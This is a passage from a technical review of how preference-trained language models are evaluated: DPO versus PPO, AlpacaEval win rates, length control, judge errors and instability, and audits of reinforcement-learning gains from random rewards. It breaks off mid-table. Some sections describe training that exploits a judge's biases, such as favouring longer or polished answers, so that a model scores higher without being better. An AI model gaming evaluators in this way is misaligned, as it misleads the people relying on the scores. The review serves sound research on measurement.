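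DPO can also need more preference data than a reward model. A reward model gives one score to a complete response, whereas DPO has to express the same judgement through the probabilities of individual tokens, each of which has to account for how the response is likely to continue. DPO's target can therefore be complicated even when the reward is simple. In a two-token example where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, the reward model's error after $n$ preference pairs shrinks roughly as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, these are about $345/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constant factors.

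That advantage depends on an estimator designed to find a small set of relevant features, which ordinary reward-model training does not use. Even so, when Shi and colleagues cut the training data from 9,000 pairs towards 1,000 in their experiments, ordinary reward models judged responses better than the reward implied by DPO's policy.

They also used the theory to reinterpret the earlier studies. They argued that DPO won the 2023 sentiment task because PPO had a weak reward model, and that PPO won in the 2024 studies because it had better rewards. This is plausible for the later results, although those studies also differed in compute and tuning. It can't fully explain the sentiment task, where DPO also beat the PPO runs that used the classifier's true scores. Under the theory, perfectly optimised PPO with the true reward should do at least as well as DPO, so those runs must have fallen short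 in optimisation, even after the tuning by Rafailov and colleagues. Repeating the sentiment task with advantage normalisation and a moving reference model would show how much of DPO's original lead was due to PPO's settings.

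## Win rate as the measure: AlpacaEval and its corrections

On open-ended tasks, the comparisons of PPO and DPO relied heavily on win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge was usually GPT-4. Papers on new methods still rely on win rates. For example, *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of DPO that gives each preference pair its own $\beta$, and tests it on AlpacaEval 2.0 against ordinary DPO with a tuned $\beta$. The new version improved the length-controlled win rate for two of the four starting models. Interpreting that result requires knowing how AlpacaEval calculates win rates and how far they can differ from what people would prefer.

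### From 805 answers to one percentage

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, most of them fairly simple instructions in English. The model under test answers each prompt, and a judge compares its answer with a stored answer from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023. The judge is also GPT-4 Turbo. Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the software randomises the order.

According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the judge outputs a single token naming the better answer, and the software reads the probability the judge gave each choice. A confident verdict for the tested model counts as nearly 1 and a close call as about 0.5. The win rate is the average of these 805 numbers. A full run takes a few minutes and costs less than $10, which is why researchers use it so much during development. The documentation advises against relying on it for important decisions, such as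 whether to release a model.

Write $\pi$ for the tested policy, $\pi_0$ for the opponent and $p(y\succ y_0\mid x)$ for the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y_0$. The win rate is then

$$W(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big]$$

A model's win rate against itself is 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 60% into 40%. Win rate depends on the prompts, the opponent and the judge, so a reported 60% means little unless the paper specifies all three.

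### Why win rate, and how it relates to reward

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation of a model that preference data alone can support. Their proof assumes that the score meets two conditions. Preference-consistency requires that, when there is one prompt and each model always gives the same response, the score rises with the probability that people prefer the tested model's response to its opponent's. Prevalence-consistency requires a mixture's score to be the weighted average of its parts' scores. For example, if a model behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times A's score plus 0.7 times B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

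Every evaluation is a mixture of those simplest cases, so the two conditions together leave only one form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[h\big(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $h$ can be any increasing function. Setting $h(p)=p$ gives the ordinary win rate.

Average reward belongs to the same family if the Bradley-Terry model holds. In that model, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ equals the difference between the two responses' rewards, so using this function as $h$ gives the tested policy's average reward minus the opponent's average reward, which is constant. The function is steepest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to this score, while raising it from 89% to 99% adds 2.50. The ordinary win rate counts both improvements equally, so average reward and win rate can rank two models differently.

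Real preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, but the actual rate could differ. In that case, this justification still holds for win rate but not for average reward.

The proof rules out some popular measures, including the DPO loss and a model's accuracy at ranking stored pairs. Both use stored responses that the policy may almost never write. The counter-example from Xu and colleagues also shows that a low DPO loss does not guarantee good responses. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate rather than loss.

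The argument is convincing but narrow. Some sensible measures, such as the quality of the worst of ten answers, don't meet the averaging condition. On mathematics problems, a verifier supplies information that preferences don't contain, so accuracy is usually the better measure. The proof also concerns the preferences that the evaluator cares about, which are normally people's, whereas AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo's.

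### A two-point lead on 805 prompts

With yes-or-no verdicts on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of a win rate is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}$$

At a 50% win rate on 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval reaches about 3.5 points to either side. A new method that wins 52% of direct comparisons with GRPO is only 1.1 standard errors above 50%, and two identical methods would often differ by as much. It would take about 2,400 prompts for the interval around 52% to exclude 50%. By the same formula, GPT-4's preference for PPO over DPO on 100 queries was weak evidence.

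The error is larger when both methods face a common opponent, because both win rates are uncertain. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and a lead would need to reach about 4.9 points for its 95% interval to exclude zero. But both methods answer the same prompts and tend to do well on the same ones, which reduces the error. Subtracting the two scores on each prompt and computing the standard error of the mean difference accounts for this.

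In practice, the error can be a little smaller, because fractional verdicts usually vary less than ones and zeros and because the error shrinks as the win rate moves away from 50%. But the formula accounts only for the choice of prompts, so 1.8 points understates the uncertainty about a method, which also includes the judge's errors and the variation between training runs.

Ties can change the headline number without changing the evidence. AlpacaEval gives each model half a win when the two answers are identical, and many other evaluations treat every tie that way. Suppose a method wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50:

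| Treatment of ties | Win rate | Lead over 50% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 55% | 5 points | 3.5 points |
| Dropped | 60% | 10 points | 6.9 points |

Dropping the ties doubles both the lead and its standard error, so the lead is 1.4 standard errors either way. Counting ties as losses would give a win rate of 30%, which looks like a heavy defeat. A paper should report wins, losses and ties separately so that readers can compute whichever version they need.

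### Beating GPT-4 Turbo or beating the rival method

A claim that a new method beats GRPO is about those two methods, but AlpacaEval compares each of them with GPT-4 Turbo. The two kinds of comparison can disagree. In this invented example, each type of prompt makes up a third of the benchmark, and the numbers are Bradley-Terry rewards:

| Prompt type | Opponent | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
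| Simple questions | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Advice | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Long documents | 5 | 1 | 2 |

A wins 49% of the time against the common opponent and B wins 40%, but B wins 53% of the time in a direct comparison with A. Their average rewards are equal, at 4.33. The three measures disagree even though the judge is consistent and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. This happens because A narrowly beats the opponent on two types of prompt, while B beats A by a small margin on two types and loses by a larger one on the third.

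For a claim about two methods, comparing them directly is more relevant than comparing each with a common opponent. It also needs only one win rate, so the sampling error is easier to handle. A common opponent puts many models on one scale, but the scale loses resolution when nearly all of them beat the opponent or nearly all of them lose. This is a growing problem for AlpacaEval because its opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, is now far behind the strongest models.

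A common opponent also lets researchers reuse a baseline's score from another paper, but the comparison is valid only if both papers used the same judge and the same version of the metric. For example, the evaluation toolkit EvalScope reports the raw win rate but does not support the length-controlled one, and the two can differ by more than ten points.

### Setting the length difference to zero

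As a judge, GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers. Prompting the model to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50.0% to 64.3%, while prompting it to be concise but complete lowered the rate to 22.9%. A training method that only made answers longer could therefore look like a large improvement.

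People have a similar bias. AlpacaEval's developers collected four human judgements on each of about 650 instructions and compared several judges with the majority view. An earlier GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time. A rule that always chose the longer answer agreed 62.2% of the time, only 3.5 points less than a single human annotator. The developers suspect that this reflects how crowdworkers label more than what people really want.

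Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the opponent's. They fit a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum of features, to the judge's verdicts:

$$q=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_m\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

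The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the tested model and the opponent, $\ell$ is the length of an answer, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so extra length changes the length term less and less as the difference grows. The number $\gamma_x$ measures how hard prompt $x$ is for the opponent.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate $\gamma_x$ for each prompt from the verdicts on all the models on the leaderboard.
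2. Fit the remaining weights for each model separately, so that adding a new model does not change the scores of older ones.
3. Set the length term to zero and leave the other terms as they are.
4. Predict the probability of a win on each of the 805 prompts and average the predictions.

For example, if the model term for a prompt is −0.2, the length weight $\phi_m$ is 0.6 and the prompt term is zero, a tested answer that is one standard deviation longer has a length term of 0.46 and a predicted 56% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero lowers that chance to 45%, so the regression attributes the apparent win to length.

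The correction greatly reduced the effect of asking GPT-4 Turbo for different lengths, but it did less for some other models. The gap in this table is the win rate with verbose answers minus the win rate with concise ones, in percentage points. The last two columns give the win rate when the prompt did not ask for either:

| Model | Gap, raw | Gap, length-controlled | Win rate, raw | Win rate, length-controlled |
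|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.4 | 9.7 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.9 | 0.2 | 18.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13.8 | 12.2 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.2 | 12.1 | 15.7% | 25.3% |

The gap almost vanished for Mixtral but shrank only slightly for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread fell on average from 25% to 10%, but they measure it relative to the win rate, and most of the win rates rose. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since a request for brevity can make a model leave out something useful.

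Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase is encouraging but not conclusive, with a p-value of 0.07.

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long. This estimate can be unreliable if a method's responses are nearly always longer than the opponent's, because the regression then has few examples of equal length and has to extrapolate. Equal length may also be the wrong standard, since an answer can be longer for a good reason. If a paper reports the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average response length, readers can see how much the result depends on the adjustment.

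Other biases remain, such as a preference for lists and for style over factual accuracy. In one test by Dubois and colleagues, the correction raised the win rate of a manipulated set of answers from 3.7% to a length-controlled 12.2%, even with a safeguard in the regression. Outputs with no useful content have also scored highly, and Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that one such entry ranks at the top of the leaderboard data.

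### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and a small set of human labels can measure both. Call a comparison a true win if people prefer the tested answer. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of true wins that it calls wins. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of true losses that it calls losses. If the true win rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

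$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The second term counts the losses that the judge mistakes for wins. Solving for $\theta$ gives the estimator that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt from a 1978 method for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}$$

Suppose the measured win rate is 60% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75. The corrected win rate is $(0.60-0.25)/(0.85-0.25)=0.35/0.60$, or about 58%. With this judge, the measured win rate is too high when the true win rate is below 62.5% and too low when it is above.

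The correction is small here, but it adds a lot of uncertainty. With 805 prompts, 100 human-labelled wins and 100 human-labelled losses, the standard error grows from 1.7 points to about 5.4. Having people label 200 of the test comparisons without a judge would give a standard error of about 3.5 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to reduce the error below that of human labels alone, even with unlimited prompts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

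When the judge's error rates are the same for both methods, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by $q_0+q_1-1$, which is 0.6 for this judge. The observed gap is therefore too small, but the better method still comes out ahead.

The real danger is a judge that makes different mistakes on different methods. Suppose a new method and GRPO both have a true win rate of 50% against the same opponent, but the new method writes confident, polished answers that hide their faults. The judge's specificity is 0.75 on GRPO's answers and only 0.65 on the new method's, with a sensitivity of 0.85 on both:

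| | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's report | 55% | 60% |
| Corrected with GRPO's error rates | 50% | 58% |
| Corrected with each method's own error rates | 50% | 50% |

The judge's verdicts show a 5-point lead where there is none, and the shared correction increases it to 8 points. Lee and colleagues' estimator assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration and test data. To satisfy that assumption, researchers have to measure the judge's errors separately on each method's answers.

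### Asking the same judge again

An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same comparison. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. The test covered ten models on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, always against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. On average, two runs gave different verdicts on 5.29% of the comparisons, counting changes to or from a tie. The verdict changed at least once in 13.5% of the comparisons. The average disagreement between runs was 9.71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and 0.24% for Claude Haiku 4.5's.

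These changes mostly cancel out over 805 prompts. If every change were between a win and a loss, a 5.29% rate of change would add a standard error of roughly 0.6 points to a win rate, about a third of the error from sampling prompts. In Ayyagari's results, no model switched between losing to GPT-4 Turbo and beating it, and Gemini's top five stayed the same in every run. But two Llama models, with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, swapped ranks in four of the ten runs. Leads of 0.3 points are common in papers on new training methods.

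Ayyagari also tested whether neighbouring positions in the ranking were statistically distinguishable. With Gemini as the judge, four of the nine neighbouring pairs on AlpacaEval were not. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would not have separated them, because 805 prompts were too few. Rerunning the judge is an easy way to measure its instability, but adding prompts will usually do more to separate two close methods.

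Changing the order of the answers can have a much bigger effect. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o judge AlpacaEval answers from 15 models in both orders. They discarded 58.3% of the cases because the verdict changed with the order. Some of those pairs were probably too similar to rank, and on others the judge may have been guessing. Their judge gave verdicts without explanation, so the figure may not apply to judges that reason before giving a verdict.

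Randomising the order stops position bias from favouring either method, but the bias still adds noise and pulls the win rate towards 50%. If the verdict depends only on position in 58.3% of the comparisons, and a method wins 74% of the others, its overall win rate will be about 60%. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts gives the same 60%, but cuts the standard error on 805 prompts from 1.7 points to 1.1. This doubles the cost of judging, which is usually small next to the cost of training.

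### What a few human labels can do

Researchers often check a judge against a small human sample, report high agreement and then run their statistical tests on the judge's scores alone. Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) show that this can produce many false positives. For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually describe as almost perfect, and fell to the intended level only above 0.99. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random noise, even a small, consistent bias looks statistically significant. With yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it.

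Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to correct the result as well as to validate the judge. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average score over all the answers and adds the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the labelled ones. In the example of the polished answers, the judge gave the new method 60%. A large enough random sample of human labels would show that the judge overrated those answers by 10 points on average, so the corrected figure would be 50%. The same procedure would lower GRPO's 55% to 50%. Each method gets its own correction, so the judge's errors don't have to be equal across methods.

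The labelled answers have to be a random sample of the answers under test. Lee and colleagues show that this kind of correction becomes biased if the labels come from a collection with a different true win rate, though their own estimator still works in that case. For two newly trained models, it is safer to label a fresh random sample of each model's answers, which avoids relying on old labels or assuming constant error rates.

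How much the judge helps depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. With $N$ judged answers, of which people labelled $n$, the labels are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

labels without a judge. For 100 labels on 805 prompts and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, that is about 154. The judge in the example is right about the new method's answers 75% of the time, but its $\rho^2$ is only 0.26, so the 100 labels are worth about 130. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software also refuses to report results from fewer than 15 human labels. That is a minimum for the method to behave properly, and it is far too few to detect a difference of 2 points.

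### When the judge resembles the reward model

Like a held-out reward model, a judge guards against overoptimisation only where its errors differ from those of the training reward. If both overrate the same responses, the win rate will show a gain that people would not see. Suppose training raises the learned reward by 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale, with 0.3 coming from better quality and 0.7 from exploited errors. A judge with none of those errors would prefer the new policy to the old one 57% of the time, while a judge with all of them would prefer it 73% of the time.

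This overlap can easily arise because, as Liu et al. note, developers use language models as judges both in training, in place of reward models, and in evaluation. Preference datasets can also create it, less visibly. He et al. trained on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4, and evaluated on AlpacaEval, whose judge is GPT-4 Turbo. Both their method and the DPO baseline learned from those labels, but their method also set each pair's $\beta$ using ratings from three language models, one of them GPT-5-mini. If OpenAI's models tend to favor similar responses, the new method had one more way to learn that preference than the baseline did. There is no direct evidence that this affected the result. Repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company would be a simple test.

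The AlpacaEval leaderboard may offer an example of a shared bias. When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback lost the most places. One entry, which combined DPO with the PairRM reward model, wrote answers averaging 2,616 characters, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. This pattern is consistent with training having exploited the judge's preference for length, although the developers may also have chosen their models by their AlpacaEval scores.

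Evidence that judges favour themselves or related models is more mixed. AlpacaEval's documentation reports that judges tend to prefer the outputs of similar models. In a test by Dubois and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus gave itself a win rate 2.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, and gave three other models win rates 2.6 to 9.7 points lower than GPT-4 Turbo did. All three judges in the test ranked the models in the same order. However, those models had widely separated win rates, and a bias of 3 points could easily change the result of a comparison between two training methods.

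Human labels can reveal this problem only if they cover the final policy's answers, which is also why Reflection AI kept collecting new ratings on its latest checkpoints. Zhang and Ranganath avoid the issue in their experiments by using one trained judge for both the preference labels and the final verdicts. This is reasonable for studying optimisation, because the judge's preferences are the truth by definition. In a comparison meant to show that people would prefer a new method's responses, it would hide the most important errors, which are the cases where the judge disagrees with people.

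## Gains from random rewards: starting models that were scored too low

On a mathematics problem with one correct answer, a verifier can replace the judge, which removes the judge's bias toward long or polished responses. Scores can still be too low, because a model may solve a problem and get no credit for it. If the starting model loses many points this way, any training that teaches it to finish and present its answers will look like a better way to teach reasoning. In 2025, several papers reported large gains from rewards that carried little or no information, and at least part of those gains came from starting scores that were too low.

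### Five rewards and one starting model

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter Alibaba model pretrained extensively on mathematics. It compared five rewards in an otherwise identical set-up. The first, standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second rewarded agreement with the most common of 64 answers from the starting model, and the third rewarded only answers known to be wrong. The fourth, a format reward, went to any response containing the LaTeX answer box that evaluation software usually looks for. The fifth was 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability.

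On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, coin-toss rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 28.8 points in the first release of the paper and 29.1 in later versions. Llama and OLMo models usually gained nothing from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

The gains were also much smaller on new problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

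### A higher starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven prominent papers, including this one, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the official score from Qwen's developers or with a standardised measurement from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). In most of the seven papers, the untrained model's score was so low that the effect of the training was unclear. In quite a few, the trained model scored below the official or standardised score for the untrained model.

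For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Shao and colleagues had a starting score of 49.4%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The choice between them changes the gains a lot:

| Reward | Final score | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority answer | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect answer | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Coin toss | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
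| Answer box | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The coin-toss reward produces 74% of the gain from correct rewards when measured from the lower starting score, and 46% when measured from the higher one. The format reward produces no gain over the higher starting score. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, made the same adjustment with rounder numbers and found gains of about 5 points from random rewards and 15 from correct ones.

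This subtraction is only a rough correction because it mixes two evaluation set-ups. If the better set-up also added 15 points to the trained models' scores, the original gains would stand. Some evidence suggests it wouldn't. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and learned from correct rewards. These scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues reported. They did not test a model trained on random rewards, so the 6.5 points in that row are less certain. Prabhu is an author of both the audit and *A Sober Look*, so the two are not fully independent.

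### How a model loses points it could have had

The audit lists prompts, answer parsing, sampling temperature, response length limits and the lack of solved examples as possible causes of low starting scores. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* summarises its findings for each paper. The suspected fault in three papers, including one on VeriFree, a method that trains without a verifier, was a temperature at or near 0. In a paper that rewarded the model's own confidence, the untrained model did not follow the requested answer format on GSM8K. With the usual answer box, it scored higher than the trained model. The starting model for Intuitor, another confidence-based method, matched or beat the trained one when its prompt contained a few solved examples. The summary gives no definite cause for the low starting score in the last paper, which was on self-training.

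The prompt alone can account for a difference of this size. Shao and colleagues made the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", and its MATH-500 score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, although it had no way to run the code. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that a prompt of meaningless LaTeX placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points, only 2 points less than training with coin-toss rewards did. The scores of general-purpose models also depend on the prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models improved by about 60% when the researchers stopped using a prompt template.

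A base model, which has only been pretrained, is especially hard to score. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that such a model has learned to produce likely text, which is not always a correct answer. If the prompt uses the labels "Question" and "Answer", a likely continuation might be a wrong answer followed by an explanation of the mistake, as in a textbook. A wrong response therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

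Answer parsing matters more on some benchmarks than on others. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the stored responses of released models from before and after reinforcement learning twice, first with answer extractors from public code, several of which look in the answer box first, and then with a single extractor that also accepts a plain statement such as "The correct answer is B". The models were trained on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. For four pairs of 7B models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 under the second scoring, because the models had often given the right answer outside the box before reinforcement learning.

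On MATH-500 and GSM8K, however, the untrained and trained models both used the box for 96% to 97% of the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, so the box explains little of the gain there. Lyu also found almost no format effect in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, so the 82% can't be assumed to apply to other papers. Anyone with the stored responses can repeat the check on an ordinary processor without retraining.

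### Replies from the audited papers

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained model at 51.7%, which would cut the gain from 37.6 points to about 22. The one-example paper also used a language model to look for correct answers outside the answer box. The resulting scores were very close to those from the standard software, so unboxed answers can't explain much of the gain. Repetition may explain more, since about 40% of the untrained 1.5B model's responses and 20% of the 7B model's ended in repeated text, which can prevent a final answer.

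The same paper contains a strong baseline that needs no training. Putting the training example into the prompt as a solved problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 75.4%. The model also reached 75.4% when Shao and colleagues trained it on that example. The evaluations differed, so the exact match is a coincidence, but it is hard to claim that training taught the model much that the prompt could not supply.

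The Spurious Rewards team agreed that starting scores from different papers are hard to compare because scores depend on the prompt, but reported that their results held across several prompts. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points but says that gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in capability. It recommends using random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control in future work.

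### How far a score can move by itself

A good measurement of the starting model also has to average out noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems from another competition) and MATH-500, changing one part of the evaluation at a time:

| What changed | Reported size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Random seed for sampling answers | up to 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
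| Temperature | up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens | up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | up to 8 points on AIME |
| Evaluation software | 0 and 4.5 points for two models on AIME |

Short limits on response length also lowered scores by cutting answers off. Instruction-tuned models did worse without the chat template used in their training.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth about 3.3 points, and two lucky answers look like an improvement of 6.7 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that learned from a stronger model's reasoning, scored 28.7% on average, with a standard deviation between runs of 4.8 points, or about one and a half problems.

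Averaging ten evaluation runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, reduces this sampling noise to about 1.5 points. But the runs all use the same problems, so the average still has a standard error of almost 7 points as an estimate of how the model would do on other problems of the same kind. Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of that error, as it does on AlpacaEval. None of these figures includes the variation between training runs.

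Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with the same software, several seeds and suitable settings for each model. The table gives the gains over the starting model for five of them, in percentage points:

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
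| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.0 | +2.0 | +12.6 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but these disappeared on retesting. DeepScaleR still showed gains on both exams. Reinforcement learning on base models produced real gains on MATH-500, but the gains for the Qwen2.5-Math models mostly did not carry over to AIME 2025. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.9% on MATH-500, higher than any of the three retested models that other groups had trained from the same base. Open Reasoner Zero was the exception, beating the official instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of six benchmarks.

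### Why a coin toss can change a policy

The model trained with coin-toss rewards gained 6.5 points even though it started at 64.3%. In theory, the average change should be zero, because a random reward has the same expected value for every policy.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues studied the problem with a two-armed bandit, a task in which the policy only chooses between two actions. Both actions paid the same on average. Suppose the policy starts by choosing A with probability 0.85 and B with probability 0.15. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, with the reward itself as the advantage. Measured on the log-odds of A, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.15 when the policy chooses A and −0.85 when it chooses B. With an average reward of $\bar r$ for either action, the average update is

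$$\bar r\,(0.85\times 0.15-0.15\times 0.85)=0$$

The policy tries A more often, but each trial of B has a larger effect, so the two cancel. In the experiment, REINFORCE favoured neither action, while GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start.

The clip in GRPO's objective is probably a cause. With $\epsilon=0.2$, repeated steps on one batch can raise B only to 0.18 before the incentive ends. The limit for A would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. The incentive to lower B ends at 0.12, and the incentive to lower A ends at 0.68. Rewarding B and penalising A both favour B, and the clip limits both, but it never limits rewarding A.

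Oertell and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient more closely than PPO and GRPO do, left performance flat under random rewards and improved it under correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another, so a single run with random rewards is a poor control.

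A model that drifts towards its existing habits improves only if those habits are good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59%, roughly half of the reported gain. Llama models wrote no code before training, and OLMo2-7B-SFT was less accurate when it wrote code, so the same drift would not have helped them.

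Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the effect of the clip, and the average gain disappeared. This suggests that the clip caused the gain but doesn't prove it, because some individual runs without a clip still improved a lot, and the more stable versions of the test made only an eighth as many updates.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites work that found the clipping effect too small to provide a learning signal. It also describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Memorisation could therefore also explain why random rewards worked on MATH-500 but hardly at all on AIME 2025.

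Neither memorisation nor a peculiarity of Qwen can fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that combined a mathematics instruction with random tokens in place of a question. These prompts contained no questions to memorise, yet accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

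### When the model already knows the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, proposed that uninformative rewards help when the model is already good at the task. They measured this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, and called a good match "model-task alignment". They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DAPO, on mathematics and on logic puzzles. The changes below are in percentage points, and Operation is a set of puzzles with newly defined mathematical operations:

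| Model and test | Match | Start | Correct reward | Random reward | Format reward |
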